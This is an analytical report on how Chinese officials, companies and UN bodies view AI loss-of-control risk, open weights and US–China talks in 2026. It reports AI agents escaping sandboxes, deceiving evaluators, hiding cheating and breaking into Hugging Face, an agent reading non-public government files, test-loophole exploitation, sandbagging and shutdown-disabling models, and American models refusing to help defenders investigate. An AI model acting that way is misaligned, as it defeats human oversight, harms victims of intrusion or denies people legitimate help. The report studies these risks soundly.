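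The essay never mentions human extinction, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke observed in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The minister also does not suggest that China should slow down. In Cowhig's translation, innovation is the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presented the essay to foreign readers as a call for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, needed because technology was moving faster than the law.

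### The Hugging Face break-in on state television

In July OpenAI was running a cybersecurity exercise with AI agents when some of them escaped and broke into Hugging Face. On 21 September an independent scientific panel of the United Nations published a review of the incident under a title that mentioned the risk of losing human control. Six days later China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, used the review in a long report on how countries could deal with AI that oversteps its limits.

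CCTV reported that OpenAI had kept the agents in separate environments, but that they found a way to communicate with one another. They then deceived their evaluators, tried to hide their cheating and got into Hugging Face's systems. According to the broadcast, no human had ordered any of this. Liu Dian of Fudan University compared the incident to a prison break and added that Hugging Face did not know at first who was attacking it.

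Zeng Yi said the agents had learned this behaviour from the internet, which is full of examples of people solving problems dishonestly, and that nobody had trained them well enough not to copy such methods. He said the agents had no wish to hurt anyone, but their way of solving the problem was unacceptable, and he called this the real risk of AI.

The report then described an incident in Australia. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had disclosed that in June an OpenAI agent entered a government website for health insurance statistics without permission and read files that were not public. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, in an email to a public address. Liu Dian said that agents could in theory also reach police systems or traffic lights.

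Both main examples in CCTV's report came from OpenAI, but CCTV said that the break-in, though it happened in the United States, raised a question for every country. Zeng blamed weak regulation, including in the United States, and thought better safeguards would have prevented most such escapes. The report presented China's new AI Safety Governance Framework as part of the answer. Under the framework's rules, a person must approve risky actions, and each agent needs its own identity and limited permissions.

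Another guest, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, warned that no framework can guarantee safety. Sun wanted tests that get stricter as systems become more capable, outside evaluators with confidential access, mandatory reporting of serious accidents and near misses, and proof that a company can interrupt its agents. These demands resemble what many American safety researchers want, but they do not include a pause.

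### The argument against a pause

The Chinese speakers gave different reasons for refusing to slow down, but together their reasons make an argument with four premises:

1. AI is dangerous, but governments can govern it.
2. Falling behind in AI is itself a danger.
3. The country in the lead gains from a freeze.
4. American export controls show that the offer is in bad faith.

If all four are true, China should regulate AI at home, keep building it and refuse any pause that American companies design.

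Chinese policymakers largely hold the first premise, according to the Singapore news outlet CNA, but some Chinese experts doubt it for the most powerful systems. MIRI records that Zeng told a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders in April that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. A defender could reply, as Sun does, that governance only has to make accidents rarer, catch them early and limit the damage. This is a good answer for agents that break into a website, because the victim can repair the system and the developer can change the safeguards, but it does not help if the first serious failure makes recovery impossible.

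The second premise applies to AI the official doctrine that failing to develop threatens *anquan*. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing and says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. China depends on foreign technology that other governments can cut off, so its fear of falling behind is more than an excuse.

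But Donald Trump reasons the same way. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said in September, dismissing calls to slow down. If falling behind is intolerable for both countries, neither can stop. Xiao Qian described this on CCTV as a security dilemma. Each side believes it has to win, so safety may receive less than a tenth of total investment while the models keep getting stronger. Xin Qiang of Fudan told Chen Qingrui that a winner-takes-all approach would make it harder to agree on common rules. Xin was criticising Washington, but the point applies to Beijing too.

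China replies that catching up differs from trying to dominate. That justification for moving fast was more convincing when China was far behind. The United States still leads, but Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, proudly quotes a Stanford report that puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%.

Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, expressed the third premise when telling Qi that a leader who finds it harder to keep the lead will "want everyone else to slow down". Whether a slowdown helps the leader depends on who stops. If American models are six months ahead and both countries stop for a year, the lead is still six months when they start again. If only the Americans stop, China catches up halfway through the year. Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a slowdown because they feared that China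 would catch up faster, a fear Xin acknowledged. Chinese commentators rejected the idea because they thought it would help the United States keep its lead.

Ma's claim is too broad, but it fits Amodei's proposal quite well. According to the Reuters account that Chen Qingrui cites, Amodei said democracies should slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China. He also wanted chip controls to slow China at the same time, so a Chinese official who accepted the plan would be agreeing to stay behind.

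China's commerce ministry took the American export controls as proof that safety was a pretext, but Amodei's fear of AI and distrust of China could both be sincere. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down. Someone who expects that may want controls so that America can slow down without being overtaken. China also has new export controls on AI, which Concordia AI was explaining to foreign readers in October.

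Xiang's reply, which is about cooperation, is harder to answer. A country that is asked to help with a global slowdown while others try to weaken it has little reason to agree, whatever it privately believes about the danger. A US rule that took effect on 19 November strengthened this argument. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Amodei's essay had called for a crackdown on remote access two months earlier. The timing does not show that the essay caused the rule, but it makes the commerce ministry's suspicion that an executive's wishes might become American policy seem less far-fetched.

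The argument as a whole is a good case against a pause on Amodei's terms, but a much weaker one against a pause that both countries could verify and that did not lock in anyone's lead. None of the commentators in the *Global Times* reports proposed such a pause.

### The official talks

The two governments launched a dialogue on AI in May 2026, the month Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing. Concordia AI found Chinese experts "cautiously optimistic" about it. In July, Xiaomeng Lu wrote for DigiChina that the dialogue was still taking shape. On 24 September, the commerce ministry announced that the two sides had discussed AI in their trade consultations for the first time. Zeng welcomed this on CCTV but wanted a more systematic channel that went beyond trade. One worry is that negotiators who handle tariffs and chips may be tempted to trade safety measures for concessions on either.

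Xi was in Washington that week, and at the end of his visit both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts told CBS News that this was useful but not a breakthrough. The events of the summer suggest why a channel would be useful. Hugging Face could not tell at first who was attacking it, and Australia waited about three months to hear from OpenAI. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government unless someone in Washington quickly told them what had happened.

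The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but Xinhua's account of the next meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), still used "artificial intelligence".

That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders, and lasted about an hour. The two sides' accounts are hard to match up. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but did not define the term.

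According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries "should" communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua's report doesn't mention guardrails or superintelligence. The agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It includes Trump's remarks on the relationship in general and on Taiwan, but none on AI.

Trump had used the word "guardrails" in September, when he offered them as an alternative to slowing down, so the phrase probably came from the American side. At the same gathering, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global rules. He could consistently want the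 two governments to agree on a few limits without a world body to enforce them. But guardrails can't bind anyone until someone specifies which systems they cover and who will check compliance.

On the most cautious reading, the leaders agreed to keep talking about AI risk, and each described this in his own preferred terms. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes the consultant George Chen, who expected both sides to start with farm trade because AI and chips are much harder. Xi and Trump were due to meet again in Miami in December.

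### Three readings of the official warnings

Foreign observers disagree about why Chinese officials warn of uncontrolled AI while refusing to slow down. The officials may really fear it, may be thinking mainly of the Party's power, or may be addressing the Global South.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to advanced AI development, has collected the best evidence that Chinese officials really fear AI. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In November 2024 Xi publicly agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Since then TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has described models that disable their own shutdown, and the Communist Party journal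 *Qiushi* has printed a sentence on human survival.

According to the China Media Project, Matt Sheehan argued before the *Qiushi* article appeared that the official idea of AI *anquan* was beginning to include foreign worries, especially about existential risk. The *Qiushi* sentence fits this argument better than any earlier Party text, but it does not show how many leaders share the worry. The article's practical proposals begin with weather and health.

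Xi's own words are less clear. Rebecca Arcesati, another DigiChina contributor, thinks his phrase "loss of control" probably refers to AI systems that go wrong. She thinks his distinction between inherent and secondary risks may show concern about flaws in the models themselves. But she finds no clear evidence that the leaders worry about misalignment in the way foreign safety researchers do. An essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before his July speech suggested to her a broader idea of human control, in which people keep their judgement and power in a world full of AI. People could lose this kind of control even if AI systems followed their orders.

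The strongest evidence against real fear of catastrophe is that no one has had to give up much because of it. Chinese regulators have not made companies stop a training run over it, and Gao Wen's "development is paramount" suggests they are unlikely to. This evidence is not decisive, since American executives who speak of extinction have also kept building AI, but it suggests that the fear of catastrophe is weaker than the fear of falling behind.

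The second reading is that "control" means control by the Party. Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, introduces a French translation of Chen Yixin's essay by saying that the Party worries most about its control over politics. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, likewise singles out the threat to the regime among the minister's six risks, and the order of the list supports this reading.

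Alex Colville of the China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Those from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's suggested some but also promoted official programmes. Chinese sample tests treat such questions as a matter of national unity, so a model that dodges them counts as safe. Colville notes that some Western writers on AI safety consider AI that helps an authoritarian government shape opinion in this way a catastrophic risk.

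Still, a minister of state security would put political security first in an essay on almost any subject, so the essay is good evidence of that ministry's priorities but weaker evidence of the CAC's or Xi's. The second reading also cannot explain why TC260 wrote about models that deliberately do worse on tests, or why CCTV spent so long on agents that were not spreading political rumours. And fear of losing political control could easily lead to fear of losing control of AI, since a Party that does not tolerate independent newspapers would probably also worry about machines that ignore their instructions.

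Lu offers a version of the third reading. When Chinese models lagged, she writes, officials thought the safety of the underlying models was a distant problem. Now that the models are near the frontier, she argues, China needs to show that it shares other countries' concerns if it wants to lead, particularly in markets where it competes with American companies. Kendra Schaefer, also writing for DigiChina, sees the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as a way to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. Chen Yixin's essay also supports this reading, because it calls AI an "international public good" and promises to narrow the "intelligence gap".

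Diplomacy explains the setting of many warnings better than their content. A government that wanted only to please poorer countries would talk about access, computing power and training, as Chinese diplomats do at length, and would not need to warn that AI may escape control. Such warnings are also an unlikely way to promote open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Some of the most specific warnings are in Chinese and address a domestic audience, including TC260's framework for companies and CCTV's report for the general public.

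The three motives probably vary in weight across the state. TC260's drafters and the scientists on CCTV seem to be worried about AI itself. The Ministry of State Security is worried about threats to the Party and about American hackers, and the foreign ministry wants to win customers. Xi's phrase "always under human control" suits all of them, which may be why he keeps using it. Arcesati suggests watching what the government does next. More money for technical safety research would be evidence of real fear, while tighter control of the industry alone would fit political motives just as well.

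## What Chinese AI companies say and do about extreme risks

Scientists and officials have written most of the Chinese warnings about loss of control, but companies train the models and decide how to test and release them. Company leaders talk much more about reaching AGI than about what could go wrong. In the second half of 2026, however, Zhipu and Moonshot both tried to limit how much their newest models would help hackers, although they still planned to publish the weights.

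### What the company leaders say

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, whose model surprised the industry in early 2025. "Our destination is AGI," he said in a 2024 interview quoted in the newsletter High Capacity. DeepSeek told job applicants in June 2026 that humanity is on the eve of AGI, according to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press.

Liang also co-wrote a DeepSeek paper, cited in Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), in which the researchers warn that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". An agent may be untrustworthy just because it makes mistakes or cheats on tests, so the word does not show that Liang fears a catastrophe.

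Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating. According to Thorbecke, he said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. But some of these risks have already appeared in China. Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in the closed environment of a cybersecurity test, and RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws.

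The most detailed statements come from Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who founded Zhipu (also called Z.ai). In July 2026 he told employees about a two-year plan for AGI research, which TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) calls "Touch High". Its four priorities are AI that can work on one task for weeks, teams of agents that run themselves, "full self-training", and safety governance.

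字母榜 explains that under full self-training, an AI would write the training code, prepare the data, start the training and use the results to design the next experiment. People would set the goal but would not have to watch every step. 字母榜 points out that people might then lose control of the system, and that developers might not understand how it makes decisions.

Tang proposed two safeguards. Zhipu would train ethics and law into a model from the start, instead of adding keyword filters afterwards. It would also spend on the order of ten billion (presumably yuan) on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to identify which internal parts of a model produce a given decision. That would be about a third of the HK$31.4 billion that Zhipu had just raised by selling new shares. But Zhipu had announced that it would use the money for research and computing power, commercial expansion, and working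 capital, with no separate item for safety.

In September, Tang reported Zhipu's first result in recursive self-improvement. According to 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026), an AI worked by itself on a cluster of 100,000 chips and in less than two weeks tripled its throughput, the amount of work the cluster completes in a given time. The AI had made the computers more productive, not itself more intelligent, but researchers with faster computers can run more experiments. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that in November Tang called self-improvement a critical path to AGI and said that it would create new risks for human oversight.

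Other leaders sound more relaxed. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, described the AI race as a "long-term game", according to Deng (2026), in *Tencent's AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a 'long-term game'*. Yang Zhilin chose Moonshot's name because he wanted to attempt a moonshot. Both spoke at a meeting on AGI in Beijing in January 2026, along with Tang and Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists the topics as competition with the United States, open and closed models, business models, and where AI was heading. The speakers warned that the gap with the best closed American models remained wide and might grow, according to Du (2026), in *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits*.

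### Do they believe in superintelligence?

jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". This is slang for believing that human-level AI is coming without taking superintelligence (ASI) seriously. If it is true, it would help explain why the companies say so little about extinction, since most people who fear extinction are thinking of machines far more capable than people.

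At the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories defined AGI as "smart enough to do human work", not as a conscious or godlike machine, and treated it as one long-term goal among several. Zhipu has also doubted that full superintelligence will arrive by 2030, according to MoneyOval's *What makes Zhipu AI's ASI forecast different from OpenAI's vision*, though it could still expect superintelligence later.

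Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said at the company's cloud computing conference in September 2025 that AGI would be only the beginning, and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that improves itself and surpasses people. Zhipu's position is less clear. It wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and there is no obvious reason why a system that can do an AI researcher's job and improve itself would stop at the human level.

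A company could want self-improvement without expecting superintelligence if it thought a chip shortage would slow the process. Yao Shunyu may hold a similar view, since he calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes the Chinese pursuit of AGI as a bottom-up movement that arose because computing power was scarce. It also warns that Chinese laboratories may already be taking what Silicon Valley would recognise as early steps towards AGI, but under other names.

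The claim fits how most Chinese companies talk, but it is wrong about Alibaba and reveals little about what Zhipu is trying to build. The post presents it only as an impression and says opinion could shift quickly.

### Promises and published tests

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework, to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below that level. Lee notes that Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories.

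In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a domestic pledge organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to test their models for serious dangers, be open about what the models could do and set up safety teams. In February 2026, 13 companies signed further commitments on AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

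All these promises are voluntary, and outsiders can seldom check whether the companies keep them. Lee writes that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. For a July 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, graded nine companies and sent them a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI in the United States and Mistral in France did not answer. The institute graded mostly on public information, so a company gets little credit for tests it does not publish. Existential safety was the weakest category across the industry, so the Chinese companies were not unusual in scoring poorly on it.

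The most developed Chinese framework is still the one that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI. It uses early-warning indicators called "yellow lines" and covers dangers including persuasion, uncontrolled AI research and secret cooperation between AI systems. It follows the laboratory's "AI-45° Law", under which developers should make safety rise as fast as capability, staying close to the diagonal on a graph of the two. This is a reasonable aim but not yet a usable rule, because nobody has a unit for comparing gains in safety with gains in capability.

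The laboratory's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added practical ways to reduce the risks. The framework does not bind any company, but it could influence official rules through the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen. According to Concordia AI, he has chaired TC260's new working group on AI safety since March 2026. At the group's first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

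CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tests companies' models but publishes the results without identifying the models. According to the newsletter ChinAI, CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included tests of whether a model sought power or was hostile to humans, but an update in May 2025 reported only on hallucinations, or made-up facts. A new version in February 2026 added deception and loss of control. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on personal devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This is roughly what one would expect, because the companies' regulators mostly check content.

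Chinese safety research is growing, but largely outside the companies. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and the research groups are concentrated in universities. Industry shows some signs of change. In October 2026 Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that DeepSeek was working against reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task.

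### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Zhipu announced its GLM-5.3 model in mid-August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it was nearly as good at hacking as the best American models, and that the vulnerabilities found included some in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers. Its general knowledge was less impressive. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it scored 42.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, behind some older American models.

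Zhipu usually publishes a model's weights, but this time it held them back because of the hacking risk. Selected security partners would test the model first under controlled conditions, and everyone else would get it about two weeks later. Zhipu also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs for their maintainers. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety had recommended something similar in London in April.

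The two-week delay gave defenders only a short head start. After finding a flaw, someone must write a repair, test it and get thousands of organisations to install it, and hospitals and power companies are often slow to update their software. Zhipu also admitted that it could not control how people changed the model once the weights were public. Nor could it withdraw the model if defenders' tests came too late.

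Moonshot tried a different method in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), it removed cyber-related material from both the text the model learned from and its reinforcement learning exercises, while keeping general coding. This is a great advantage for an open model, because users can train away a habit of refusing more easily than they can restore knowledge the model never had.

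However, the method is limited because much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from general skill at programming and long tasks, which Moonshot cannot remove without ruining the product.

Moonshot said it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limits what it can release, but the limit rises as other companies' models improve. If American companies release models that are better at hacking next year, Moonshot can publish a more dangerous model than K3.1 Pro and still meet that aim.

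The Chinese government had proposed export controls a week earlier. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and would restrict tools that find software flaws. It probably did not prompt Moonshot's decision, because the company must have chosen its training data well before the draft came out. But officials had been discussing export limits with AI companies since at least July, so Moonshot may have expected the rules.

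### Concordia AI's Risk Monitor

Concordia AI runs its own tests of Chinese and foreign models and publishes the results, with the models named, on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, Concordia scores how capable a model is and how safely it behaves, then combines the two scores into a Risk Index that rises with capability and falls with safety.

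*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, on the first report, describes how the highest index of any model tested so far rose over a year:

| Area | Rise in the highest Risk Index |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |
| Loss of control | 50% |

These figures track the riskiest model in each area, so they do not mean that the average model became that much more dangerous, though an attacker needs only one such risky model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

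Risk levels differed widely between companies within both China and the United States, though the best results were American. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in every area. Risk from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models rose early, then fell in the cyberattack, biological and chemical categories. Some models from both countries got rapidly worse, with biological risk rising steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan and loss-of-control risk rising steeply for xAI's Grok.

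Concordia AI found in its report on the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This is most likely because misuse is easier to train against. A developer can collect thousands of requests for help with poisons or hacking and train the model to refuse them. Chinese companies already have teams and question banks for this, because regulators require models to refuse political questions. The British government's warnings about hackers, and Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, also gave companies a clear danger to work on.

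Developers have no such list for loss of control. They have to find out whether a model deceives its testers or pursues a goal in ways nobody wanted, and a test is of little use if the model recognises that it is being tested. Penalising every lie that testers catch could also teach a model to lie better. Developers are also under less pressure to work on the problem, since Asia Society found loss of control largely absent from the laboratories' priorities.

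By August, the risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed what Concordia AI called a key threshold. Concordia AI launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes in the tests may explain part of the increase.

### The argument over open weights

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so Chinese companies have more at stake than most American ones in the argument over whether open release is safe. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall a model after release, and that users can get past its safeguards through fine-tuning, a short period of extra training. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the same case against open release to the US Senate in 2023. As 字母榜 summarises it, the developer of an open model cannot see who is using it, cut off a criminal or repair a fault in the copies.

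The safeguards may also be weak to begin with. An evaluation of GLM-5.2 found it only a few months behind the best American models in capability but far behind in safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

*Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports Tang Jie's argument that security comes from openness, not barriers. Outsiders can inspect an open model and find problems that its developer missed or kept quiet about. Defenders can run it on their own computers without sending confidential code to a foreign company. Moonshot adds that open models let many more organisations check their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. Open models are also cheap, which is why governments in poorer countries want them.

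Zhipu's best example of the benefits of publishing weights is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face investigated it with GLM-5.2, an open model, after American frontier models refused to help because their safeguards apparently could not distinguish defenders from attackers. GLM-5.2 was clearly useful, but an American company could have solved the same problem by giving known defenders a less restricted version of its model. The case is therefore better evidence against poorly targeted refusals than for publishing weights.

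The two sides often have different dangers in mind. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* argues that attackers generally have the advantage, and gives the example of a malicious user who releases a deadly pathogen. AI might help scientists develop a vaccine, but this would take a long time and many people would die first. Zhipu and Moonshot talk about software, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. Openness may well help defenders on balance against hackers, at least those who keep their systems up to date. Openness is much harder to justify for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because people can't be protected from a disease with a software patch.

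Not all Chinese experts agree with the companies. CAICT has warned that open-source communities make misuse easier, noting that people could set up KawaiiGPT, a hacking tool shared on GitHub, in under five minutes. ChinAI adds that other analysts found such tools technically unimpressive. The legal scholars Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University think that open models do not urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in capability could quickly change this. Concordia AI reports that they want a permanent centre to assess each open model and classify it by its capability and how far it could spread.

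Beijing has so far mostly favored open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* concludes that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, because they allowed their release. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the government may introduce stricter rules for some models than for others. Concordia AI similarly told its readers that the October export controls did not mean the end of open weights.

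### How chips, money and the state shape what companies say

Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* studied six leading developers and found that they still relied on Nvidia, and Asia Society heard that they train frontier models mostly on foreign chips through partners abroad. Several people in the industry told Asia Society that American chip controls harm safety, because a laboratory short of computing power will test its models less thoroughly. Their argument has merit, since thorough tests of agents need a lot of computing power. But the shortage does not explain why DeepSeek withholds the results of tests it has already run.

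Companies have a financial incentive to talk about AGI. *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) describes Zhipu as putting AGI before quick profits. Tang's letter came days after the share sale. Around the time MiniMax's shares fell almost 18% in a day, its chief executive, Yan Junjie, promised in a letter to take no salary until the company reaches AGI. DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan in June. These leaders may believe what they say about AGI, but they also had investors to reassure.

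Chinese customers pay little for text-based AI, so the companies look abroad for growth, and releasing model weights for free is good advertising. Some companies therefore have a commercial reason to describe openness as safe. Alibaba has kept some of its models closed, and leaders of other laboratories told Asia Society that this was a business decision.

The Chinese state can put pressure on AI companies in several ways. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. Content rules are a more immediate threat to a developer than any catastrophe, because one politically sensitive answer can endanger its business. The commerce ministry has discussed export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to the research firm Trivium China. RANE says officials considered making it an offence to leak Chinese model technology.

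Even so, companies can argue in public about questions the government has not settled. Tang published his defence of openness in July, days after Reuters reported on the possible export limits. Xi praised open source at WAIC the same week, so Tang's position took little courage, but he was arguing against an option that officials were seriously considering.

Liu Shaoshan, the Shenzhen robotics researcher, argued that American companies gain from calling their products dangerous. Chinese companies have much less to gain. A company leader who said his own open model might cause a disaster would give Beijing a reason to stop him exporting it. He would also attract attention in Washington. Lawfare reports that after the launch of Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" over the alleged copying of American models. Most Chinese companies' silence about catastrophe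 is therefore weak evidence that their leaders are not worried. Tang's remarks about oversight are also more credible because he had little to gain from them.

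## Governments elsewhere in Asia, Africa and Latin America

Few governments in the Global South have a domestic company that could train a frontier model. Their officials and businesses download open-weight models, often Chinese ones, or pay American companies for access. At international meetings, these governments mainly ask for capacity building, which means help getting the computing power, data, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. Several have also signed warnings about severe risks from AI, but they rarely put those risks first.

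### What governments told the United Nations

In the first half of 2026, the United Nations asked governments, companies, academics and civil society groups what an international discussion of AI should cover. It received more than 1,500 written submissions from every region, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high.

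This comparison is useful but rough. The UN counted all governments together, so the result doesn't show how far Kenya's priorities differ from Germany's. "Safety" can also mean anything from protecting children to preventing human extinction, and many who ranked it first may have been thinking of child protection.

The consultation was held to prepare for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up by consensus in August 2025. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They could compare policies and look for common ground but could not make rules; the United Nations says the dialogue "is not a regulatory or enforcement body". A second session will follow in New York in May 2027, but the dialogue has no mandate to meet after that (Tanner, Kerry and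 colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Geneva session and afterwards listed four points on which they saw growing agreement. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, these were AI's promise for development, the persistent gaps in computing power and skills, human rights (especially the protection of children), and the need for international cooperation. Loss of control was not among them, although human oversight of AI was one of the four themes on the agenda. On the first point, the chairs added that countries need "capacity, not access alone". A ministry that can use a foreign chatbot still lacks capacity if nobody there can test it or adapt it to local languages.

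### The UN's scientific panel on loss of control

The resolution that created the dialogue also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members come from all regions and serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the Geneva session. According to Tanner and colleagues, it said that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. It also found that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary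 report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, by itself or through malicious users. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. A delegate could therefore use the same report to argue for more data centres in Africa or for stricter controls on American laboratories.

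The panel's first brief on a single topic came out on 21 September and dealt with the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio explained that researchers had long expected loss of control to require three conditions: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that lets the AI do so. All three came together in a real system in July.

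The panel concluded from this that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If agents can understand a safeguard and plan around it, making the test environment more secure may not help for long. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security between states.

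In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treated a company's negligence as a technical mystery. They think existing rules on corporate liability would do more good than alignment research. They are right that regulators can fine a careless company without a theory of machine goals. But the panel did mention the company's careless security, and liability works poorly when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for. It would also be hard for a victim in Nairobi to sue a company in San Francisco.

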